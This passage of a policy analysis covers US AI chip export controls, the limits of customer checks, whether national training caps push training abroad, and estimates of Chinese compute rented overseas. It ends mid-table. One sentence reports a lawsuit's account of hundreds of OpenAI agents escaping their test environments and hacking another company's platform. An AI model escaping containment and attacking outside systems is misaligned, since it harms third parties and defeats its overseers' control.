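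Each Tier 2 country could receive 790 million TPP in licensed chips from 2025 through 2027. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the quota equaled about 49,900 H100s. The law firm Perkins Coie likewise put it at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips counted as 2.5 H100s, so about 20,000 of them would have filled the quota.

The quota covered the whole period, so a country that filled it in 2025 could get no more licensed chips until 2028, except to replace any that broke or left the country. Chips that had arrived before 2025 didn't count against it. Washington could raise a country's quota by up to 100 percent if its government gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

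Converted into H100s, the framework's main limits were as follows:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country quota with full assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
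| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Fifty thousand H100s in a single cluster at 40 percent utilization could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. That was the size at which BIS began to control the finished model. BIS was counting on frontier training runs growing well past that size by 2027, which looks reasonable given that OpenAI alone could use about 35 times one country's quota by the end of 2025.

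The exception for small orders let any buyer outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. These orders did not reduce the country's quota, because BIS counted only licensed shipments against it. A university or hospital could therefore buy what it needed. That many H100s would take well over two years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

To keep corporate groups from splitting orders among subsidiaries, BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company. It also excluded sales through distributors. But the exporter relied on the buyer's signed statement that the purchase was within the limit. Ten companies with a concealed common owner could have collected 17,000 H100s in a year, enough to finish the same run in under three months. Like a customer check, a quota system of this kind depends on knowing who owns each buyer.

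### Approved operators and where they could build

A company planning a large data center in a Tier 2 country could avoid the country quota by becoming a validated end user, an operator that BIS had vetted in advance. Companies based in Tier 1 could apply for the universal version of this status, which let them build anywhere outside Tier 3 with one approval. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI compute outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

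An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries together, and it had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. Its Malaysian data centers alone could have held more compute than Malaysia's whole quota. But for every chip it placed there, it needed about 13 of the same kind somewhere else. The percentages let American companies expand in any one Tier 2 country only as fast as they expanded elsewhere, mostly in the United States and its close partners.

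Companies based in Tier 2 could apply for national validated end user status, separately for each country. This status came with its own allowance, which was set to rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set the allowance about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. Several national operators could work in one country, each with a full allowance. With three of them, a Tier 2 country could have held nearly a million H100s by 2027, on top of its quota of 50,000. That quota, which got most of the attention, applied only to buyers BIS had not vetted.

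To be approved, an operator needed security at the level the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, windowless server rooms, and either round-the-clock guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. It could have no ties to the Chinese military. It had to account for its chips twice a year, and a national operator also had to give BIS a list of its current customers. National applicants had to show how they would verify that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

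Operators also had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from companies based in Tier 3. A data center company that wanted Nvidia chips in bulk would have had to give up Huawei's. This directly addressed the fear that host countries would drift toward Chinese technology, but it applied only to companies that sought the status, so a government could still have bought Huawei chips for its own offices.

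### Control over finished models

Limits on chips achieve less if a developer can send the finished model anywhere. The framework therefore also controlled model weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and copying them costs almost nothing. BIS required a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer has not published) if its training took 10^26 FLOP or more. BIS would presume denial of a license if the recipient was based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 could still store such weights in most of the world if the facility was secure enough.

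The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on restricted American chips. BIS could therefore claim authority over models trained on a rented cluster of those chips, even though it had earlier interpreted its rules to mean that the rental itself was not an export.

BIS exempted published weights, as well as modified versions of published models with additional training of up to 25 percent or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, whichever was higher. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because stealing such a model would offer no advantage over using the free one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time anyone, including a Chinese developer, published a stronger model.

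### What Chinese renters could still have done

The framework allowed rentals to Chinese firms for most uses but restricted training above the weight threshold. To receive chips under the Tier 1 exception, a company had to certify that it would not rent them to anyone based outside Tier 1 for training a controlled model. Approved operators accepted the same restriction, but they could rent chips to a Chinese company for running models or sell it access to a finished model. BIS wrote that it would prohibit these uses only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

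BIS also warned providers, including those inside the United States, about customers with a parent company outside Tier 1, such as a Chinese company's American subsidiary. If such a customer wanted to train a controlled model, the provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that went ahead without doing either risked aiding a violation.

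Tencent's arrangement with Datasection shows how much this would still have allowed. A Japanese company that installed its chips in Japan would have had no quota, but it would have had to promise that Tencent would not train a closed model of 10^26 FLOP or more on them. Tencent could still have used all 15,000 Blackwell chips to serve its users or to train smaller models. A developer that planned to publish its weights could also have argued that the restriction didn't apply, even though the weights would have been unpublished during training. The text leaves that case open.

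The quotas would have affected Chinese renters indirectly, by limiting the supply of chips in Southeast Asia. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, too many for the small-order exception. A local owner without approved status would therefore have needed a license, which would have given BIS a chance to ask about the customer before the chips were shipped. The purchase would also have used about 12 percent of Indonesia's quota through 2027, and Indonesian officials might well have asked why a Chinese start-up should get that much.

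Whether this was strict enough depends on which Chinese uses matter. The framework would have obstructed frontier training but let China's internet companies keep renting chips for everything else. Egan and Heim wanted something fairly close to this, but they would have refused only companies on a list, while BIS applied its restriction to every company based outside Tier 1, including Indian and Swiss developers.

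### Objections and withdrawal

Many American technology companies warned before the rule was published that it would disrupt and harm their business, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). Their complaint had some merit. Every sale of an advanced chip abroad would now need a license, an exception or an approved customer. Licenses would generally last one year instead of four, and each application would need a purchase order. A cloud company with universal status would have to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data center. BIS expected only about 800 additional filings, which suggests it thought the exceptions would cover most of the trade. It was probably right about small buyers, but the limits on placement mattered much more than the paperwork to a cloud company trying to build quickly in Southeast Asia.

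Foreign governments had a different grievance, which was that the framework sorted American partners into two classes and put many in the lower one, Tier 2. Poland and Portugal were both in Tier 2 despite being members of NATO. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out that it restricted chip exports to some EU members and not others. The default quota was also the same for every Tier 2 country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, would have got the same number of licensed chips as Malta. A uniform quota is simple to administer and avoids an argument with each government over its share, but it is hard to see a security reason for it, because it doesn't depend on how likely a country is to let chips be diverted.

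The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it. BIS said it made the decision because the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status."

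BIS had difficulty replacing the framework. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The stated plan was to rescind parts of the framework and put something simpler in its place. PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) says the withdrawn draft would have required American approval for advanced chip exports worldwide, which sounds much like the rule it was meant to replace. The framework stayed on the books, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In the meantime, Washington negotiated individual chip agreements with Gulf states.

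The quotas were withdrawn before anyone had to comply with them, so we can't tell from the withdrawal whether they would have worked. It does show that a worldwide quota antagonizes many governments and companies at once, most of which have nothing to do with Chinese training runs. A customer check antagonizes fewer of them, but that advantage matters little if the check misses the customers it is meant to find.

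### What a provider can and cannot see

Providers know the most about the deals that matter most for frontier training. When a company leases thousands of linked chips for years, the provider knows the contract, the type of cluster, how the chips are connected and how many hours they run. Few customers sign such leases, so government staff could investigate each one. Chinese firms have also had little reason to hide, because their rentals were legal. The press knows about Tencent's and INF Tech's deals, but American officials had no legal ground for refusing them.

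Once customers can be refused, the obvious way for them to hide is behind a shell company. The ownership test counts anyone with 25 percent of a company as a beneficial owner, but five investors with 20 percent each would all fall below that threshold. The provider would then have to show that one of them exercised substantial control, which is much harder to establish from a register. Egan and Heim placed some hope in an American rule, due to start in January 2024, that would make companies registered in the United States disclose the people who control them. A shell in Singapore or the British Virgin Islands, however, is only as transparent as the local register. Egan and Heim concede that determined customers will continue to disguise themselves.

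Resellers can make it hard for a cloud company to know who is using its chips. Suppose an American company rents chips to a Malaysian firm, which rents them to a Singaporean one, which rents them to a developer in Beijing. The American company can identify its own customer thoroughly and still not know who is training a model. Asking about sub-renters helps if the Malaysian firm answers honestly and has checked its own customer equally carefully. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their customers too, which was one of its better features. When a foreign company owns the chips from the start, no American provider is involved, so the US government has to attach the duty to the sale of the chips or persuade the host country to impose it. Egan and Heim favor international agreement for this reason, and warn that an American scheme alone could push customers toward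 places with looser rules.

Providers would also have to share information to notice a customer that splits its work among them to stay below the threshold.

Even a customer that identifies itself honestly may misstate what it is using the chips for. Some providers sell "confidential computing," which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data, so they may be unable to confirm whether a cluster is training a new model or answering users' questions. Chip-hours don't distinguish the two, because both can keep thousands of chips busy. The network layout helps somewhat. Egan and Heim suggest that patterns of traffic between chips might distinguish training from answering questions, but they leave that to later research. The difficulty of telling them apart was a serious weakness in the diffusion framework, because it allowed Chinese companies to rent chips for running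 models but not for training large ones, and an operator could have enforced that rule only by knowing which one a customer was doing.

Customer checks also work only if providers want to know who their customers are. A data center operator with one large Chinese tenant loses most of its income if it finds a reason to refuse that tenant. American banks were in a similar position and largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers learned to split cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 limit. A compute scheme would probably follow the same pattern. Chinese developers lose little by giving their real names while the scheme only collects them. Once the government uses those names to refuse customers, later applicants have a reason to have someone else sign for them.

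## The argument that a limit set by one country sends training abroad

Export controls restrict foreign developers. A government can also cap training by its own developers, usually because it fears what a very large model could do in anyone's hands. The standard objection is that a company forbidden to train at home will train abroad.

No country appears to have tried a cap on training compute. Several laws set a threshold in FLOP, but developers who cross it only take on extra duties and can keep training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for closer scrutiny, such as advance notice to the government and independent tests. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, used that figure, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Congress has stopped short of regulating AI, according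 to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), though that may change now that Democrats have won control of it.

Nobody has measured how much training a domestic cap sends abroad. The best-documented case of AI work moving abroad is Chinese firms renting chips there, but they did so because they could not buy those chips, not because of a limit on training.

### The American and British proposals of 2026

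Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments try to get authoritarian states to join. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for American developers at or near the frontier.

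That law would not set a limit in FLOP, and Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable," but the law could still stop particular training runs. According to a newsletter post, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed testers could block a company's internal training as well as its releases, and a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go ahead. Developers would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one; Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.

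Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, suggests a more direct limit on compute. The government could start with a temporary pause, enforced by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including secret work on better models. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 5 percent was about 87,000 H100-equivalents,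 enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days at 40 percent utilization. A percentage limit therefore slows a large developer but doesn't cap the size of its training runs. The rule would also have to count machines abroad, or a company could serve its customers from Texas and train in Canada.

Lifland and colleagues offer two further options. One would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The other would cap the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors.

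Public Citizen and three other nonprofits are seeking a stricter limit in court. On November 12, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) says they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. An injunction would bind the companies it names, so they might not escape it by moving a data center to another state or country, but it would not restrict any other developer.

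Britain has started by seeking an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Those aims do not include a limit on the size of training runs. Burnham has indicated that common principles should come before a British AI bill. This order avoids the problem of acting alone, but Britain must wait for other governments.

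### How a cap could lose both the work and the oversight

The leakage argument is strongest when the cap is fairly low. A cluster of 16,000 H100s can complete 10^26 FLOP in three months, and many countries could host one. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their chips, so moving a run could mean signing a contract with a different data center, and the researchers could direct it without relocating. If the law also forbade directing runs in other countries, the researchers could move, and investors could fund a new company in Abu Dhabi.

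The country with the cap would then gain nothing from it. A dangerous model can do the same damage wherever it was trained, and people at home can still reach it over the internet. The government would also lose oversight of the training, which it might have had if the developer had stayed at home without a cap. A government needs power over the company to require embedded evaluators and risk assessments before training, and a host country that attracted the developer by promising lighter rules has little reason to require them.

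If three runs out of ten go abroad, they may well be the three that the government most wanted to stop. A developer gains most from leaving if its next run is far above the cap, and it will leave more readily if it thinks the cap is foolish.

A cap can also disappoint its supporters even if no developer moves training abroad, because foreign rivals keep training. This isn't strictly leakage if the rivals would have trained the same models anyway, but it creates much the same political pressure. Continued foreign training is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model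 during the wait.

Lifland and colleagues think that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese developers would have less advanced American methods to steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. The slowdown would also take time to appear, because Chinese developers could still copy the models that American companies have already released.

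### What ties a developer to its home country

Very large runs are much harder to move abroad than small ones. Belfield cites a projection that a developer could attempt a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, using 5 gigawatts and after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. At 40 percent utilization, finishing that run in three months would take about 32 million H100s, more than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Few countries could supply the electricity, and none could do it quickly. A cap that applies only to runs of that size would therefore send much less training abroad than a cap at 10^26 FLOP.

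Whether developers move training abroad also depends on how long the limit lasts. Nobody would build a data center overseas to escape a 90-day wait, because the wait would end long before construction did. Renting one might be worthwhile, but only if a suitable cluster were idle. Under a permanent cap, a developer would have years to prepare to move its training abroad.

Money and security also discourage developers from moving training abroad. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and those shareholders expect it to keep doing business in the United States. They seem to tolerate some delays. Parekh notes that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the wait and the postponed training, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a delay that the company chose for itself. The reason for the delay matters more, because a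 company that gives up six weeks to guard its weights would think hard before training its best model in a building that a foreign government can enter.

Export licenses give the United States in particular leverage over developers that move abroad. If an American company left to avoid an American cap, the US government could refuse to license more chips for the host country, or license them on condition that nobody used them for training runs above the cap. The diffusion framework contained a condition of this kind for large closed models. Neither measure would affect chips already in the host country, but a frontier developer needs new ones every year or two.

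A smaller country has far fewer ways to keep its developers from moving training abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American owner. If Britain capped training on British soil, the company could train in an American data center with little effect on most of its staff. The leakage argument is therefore much more persuasive against a British cap than against an American one.

### Rules that follow the company, the chip or the market

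A government can apply its cap to training outside its territory. Belfield suggests that a country regulate models trained within its borders and models trained abroad by companies headquartered there. If the United States did this, an American developer that rented a cluster in Malaysia would still be subject to the limit.

The company could respond by moving its headquarters, as corporations have often done to save tax. If an American company reorganizes under a foreign parent and its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of that parent, American tax law generally still treats the company as American. A training cap could use the same test. The test wouldn't cover a new company that former employees founded abroad with foreign money, but the government could also restrict the employees. In October 2022, BIS began requiring American citizens and residents to get a license before helping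 certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when no American goods were involved.

Compute limits can also be built into chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe chips that would stop at a FLOP ceiling, need periodic relicensing, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Such chips would enforce the cap in any country. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware is not ready, and the millions of chips already in data centers would lack it.

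The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. Moving a training run from France to Texas therefore doesn't exempt a developer that still offers the model in the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its developer has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model.

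A company can avoid the Act by giving up European customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, but said within days that it had no plans to go, and it still sells there. The threat would have been more credible if the Act had set an outright cap on compute, since a company will accept a lot of testing to reach a market that size but may not give up its best model.

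Amodei worries most that developers will use unreleased models to build stronger ones, and a market rule does less to prevent this. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. A company could train far above any European limit, keep the model for its own researchers and sell Europeans a smaller one. A headquarters test would cover the unreleased model if inspectors could find out about it.

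### What carbon leakage suggests

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country taxes or limits carbon emissions, factories elsewhere may produce and emit more. The leakage rate is the share of that country's emissions cut that is offset by the increase elsewhere.

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 25 studies, most of which used economic models to predict leakage. Leakage rates typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. If the country also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6 percent. Studies of what happened after a policy took effect often find less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had moved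 emissions abroad, though carbon prices were low for much of the period and exposed industries received many of their permits free.

These results give grounds for doubting that all capped activity will move, since factories had many reasons to stay. The drop from 14 to 6 percent also gives some support to rules like the AI Act, which apply equally to foreign and domestic products when they are sold.

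The carbon leakage figures don't carry over to AI training, where two differences suggest that leakage would be higher. A carbon price adds a cost, often a small one, while a training cap forbids any run above it, so a developer has more to gain by leaving. A developer can also send a finished model across a border in minutes, whereas cement is expensive to ship.

An average leakage rate of 14 percent also means something different when there are only a few developers, because it amounts to about one developer in seven. A country that loses one cement maker in seven still achieves most of its cut in emissions, but a single frontier developer that leaves may build the model that the cap was supposed to prevent.

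Other differences favor the cap. The US government controls most of the supply of advanced chips, while no government has similar control over the world's supply of blast furnaces. That control could also limit leakage through prices. When a country burns less coal, coal gets cheaper and other countries burn more, which accounts for much of the leakage in the economic models. Chips that capped developers no longer wanted would likewise become available to foreign buyers, who would take them in a shortage, but the US government could refuse to license the exports.

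### Whether regulation drives developers away

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri rejects the premise that safety rules drive business abroad. Abiri argues that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, while companies can't plan when liability is unclear. Abiri also argues that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry, and cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

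This is a good answer to companies that threaten to leave over testing or reporting duties, as Altman showed in 2023 when he quickly withdrew his threat, but it is a weaker answer on caps. A cap forbids a developer to build the model at all, so certainty about the rule doesn't attract developers as it might attract a carmaker, which can still sell cars that meet an emissions standard. The United States has also drawn most of the world's private investment in AI without a comprehensive federal AI law, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors seek out regulation.

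Abiri argues that a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead won't stay ahead for long, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The same evidence weakens the case for a purely national limit. If capabilities spread that quickly, a cap in one country won't hold back the rest of the world for long.

### Joint limits and the states that stay out

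Some people conclude that a limit will hold only if the main AI powers adopt it together. Companies can't easily coordinate a limit by themselves. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit accusing the four companies of breaking antitrust law merely by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination would need government support.

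Belfield's plan for governments borrows from nuclear weapons treaties. Each country would first regulate its own developers, requiring them to announce large training runs in advance and, at a later stage, to show that a run's risks were acceptable before starting it. Auditors would receive usage reports from the biggest data centers. They might also send surprise puzzles to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with an undeclared run would answer too late.

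An International AI Agency would then check that each country was enforcing its rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would also help members share research and benefits. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes that several countries formed in 2024. Belfield's list of members includes Japan and Singapore but not Malaysia, Indonesia or any Gulf state, so some of the countries most likely to host displaced training would have to join later.

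A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join, because only those that the agency had certified could keep importing advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors would trace its owners and carry out random audits. A cutoff of chips should in principle be easier to enforce than one of nuclear equipment, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each of the nuclear goods under similar controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would also have the United States and its allies carry out the largest runs in a joint public-private project, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the end.

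The penalty for staying out would be severe for a country such as Malaysia, which can't make advanced chips, but much milder for China. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would fill 55 clusters, each able to complete 10^26 FLOP in three months. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips suggests that China would get less from them than that figure implies, but it would need only a small fraction of them to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Losing Nvidia's chips would hurt China more if it were competing to train models with a thousand times as much compute.

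A fixed cap would also become easier to get around, because better training methods let a country outside the agreement build a given model with fewer chips each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide ceiling on training runs, which experts would lower whenever a new model matched an older one's test results using less compute. Each reduction would need the consent of the governments whose developers it restricted, and would leave members with more chips they could not use for a single large run.

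China also needs a reason to sign. Belfield would offer it access to chips, but Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and a large enough lead to allow some caution. If Washington will deny China chips even if it signs, it can offer only a limit on American training, which China may value if it fears falling behind or shares the fear of losing control. If the American government had already capped its developers unconditionally, it would have less to offer, but it could more easily convince Beijing that it meant to keep its side of the agreement.

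## How much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad

No company or government publishes a total for the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Press reports, a few financial filings and satellite images point to about one million H100-equivalents, compared with perhaps two million inside China. Most of the reported chips are in Southeast Asia, and well over half may be part of a single arrangement between ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle.

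### ByteDance in Malaysia

Oracle serves ByteDance from Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that the two companies' biggest shared cluster in Southeast Asia would reach a capacity of about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. If the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, counts as 2.5 H100s, as the GB200 does, that is about 625,000 H100-equivalents.

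Satellite images offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in Johor held 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, up from 282,000 in January. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no tenant. The campus is about the right size to be Oracle's site for ByteDance, but Johor has many data centers. Epoch AI also did not observe the newest chips in operation. It judged the last four buildings almost complete in April, then assumed that construction would take three more months and that the operator would need another three to reach full capacity.

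ByteDance also rents from Aolani Cloud, which a group of investors set up in late 2023. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani would install about 500 Nvidia systems with 36,000 B200 chips for ByteDance in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion and provide as much computing power as about 90,000 H100 chips.

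The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and most of the cluster was still only planned at the time. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), an Aolani spokesperson said the company had about $100 million of hardware in operation, or 4 percent of the planned amount. The Decoder reported that Aolani had already been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Aolani stressed that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them, which kept the leases legal.

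### Tencent, Alibaba and smaller tenants

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent signed its contract with Datasection, the Japanese provider, in December 2025. The price works out at $80,000 for each of the 15,000 chips.

A much larger Tencent deal followed in October 2026. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a five-year, $7 billion agreement for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers. The chips would equal 250,000 H100s if they were all Blackwells, and 100,000 if they were all on the level of an H100. The price makes it doubtful that they are all Blackwells. Tencent would pay $70,000 per chip over five years, roughly the purchase price per chip of Aolani's planned hardware, and Oracle also has to pay for buildings and electricity, so some of the chips may be older and cheaper.

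The best-documented cluster is one of the smallest. Nscale, a British cloud company, filed a $105 million loan agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned share sale. The loan finances 2,304 B200s in Glomfjord, Norway, and the agreement names Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. as a customer. Dina (2026) notes in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that neither the agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and reported that it supplied nearly three-quarters of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025.

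ByteDance has apparently rented more from Nscale since that cluster. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's largest customer, again unnamed in the prospectus, provided 52 percent of its $140.6 million revenue. If that customer was still ByteDance, it was paying Nscale at about six times the 2025 rate. Macquarie, the Australian bank behind the loan, has lent a total of $332 million for Nscale's ByteDance business in Norway and Iceland, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026), a Chinese financial brief. If Macquarie lent the same amount per chip as in Glomfjord, that would finance about 7,300 chips.

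On December 1, the Financial Times put Nscale's agreements with Chinese companies at about $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that they are at different stages. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, while Nscale's talks with Alibaba had not produced a final deal. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels the story a rumor because the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. If the figure is right, the known chip counts probably leave out many rented chips. At Datasection's price, $3 billion would rent 37,500 chips, more than four times the roughly 8,300 in Glomfjord and Indonesia.

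Among the large companies, Alibaba's rented computing power is the hardest to estimate. Its cloud division opened a data center in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local businesses, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). Since 2023, the headquarters test has kept Alibaba from installing Nvidia's best chips in data centers like this one. It therefore leases foreign-owned data centers, according to Tom's Hardware, but nobody has reported how many chips they contain.

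Tencent's budget suggests that it rents a large amount of computing power abroad. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, a little over $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba's planned overseas spending on Nvidia hardware was higher, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent's Oracle deal would account for only about $1.4 billion a year of its planned spending. The rest could have gone to unreported rentals or to chips that Tencent hoped to buy under license.

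### What the reported deals add up to

The table converts each Blackwell chip to 2.5 H100s. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, is the only tenant here that isn't a giant internet company.

| Tenant | Operator and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | Forecast for summer 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | 100,000, models unclear | 100,000–250,000 | Press report of a signed deal |
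| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Unnamed sources; mostly planned in March 2026 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Reported contract |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Unnamed sources; planned |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,800 | Loan agreement; tenant's identity from the press |
| INF Tech | Local operator, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | Count that analysts treat as confirmed |

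The deals come to between 880,000 and 1.03 million H100-equivalents. Only the two smallest have firm chip counts, and together they make up about 1 percent of the total. The Johor cluster makes up 60 to 70 percent, so if ByteDance has only half of what SemiAnalysis expected there, the total falls by more than 300,000.

The sum could also be too low. It leaves out Alibaba, Nscale's Icelandic site, anything too small for the press to cover, and whatever capacity Chinese firms reserved in the rush before the November rule. It also leaves out deals still under negotiation. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers have discussed renting systems with Rubin chips, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

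Investment figures don't measure how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit, about $30 billion, in data center and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those projects depend on Chinese demand, but the total also includes buildings for American tenants and ordinary cloud services that use few AI chips.

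### ChinaTalk's simulation

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published the most detailed estimate of China's compute. It counted every source it could find, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
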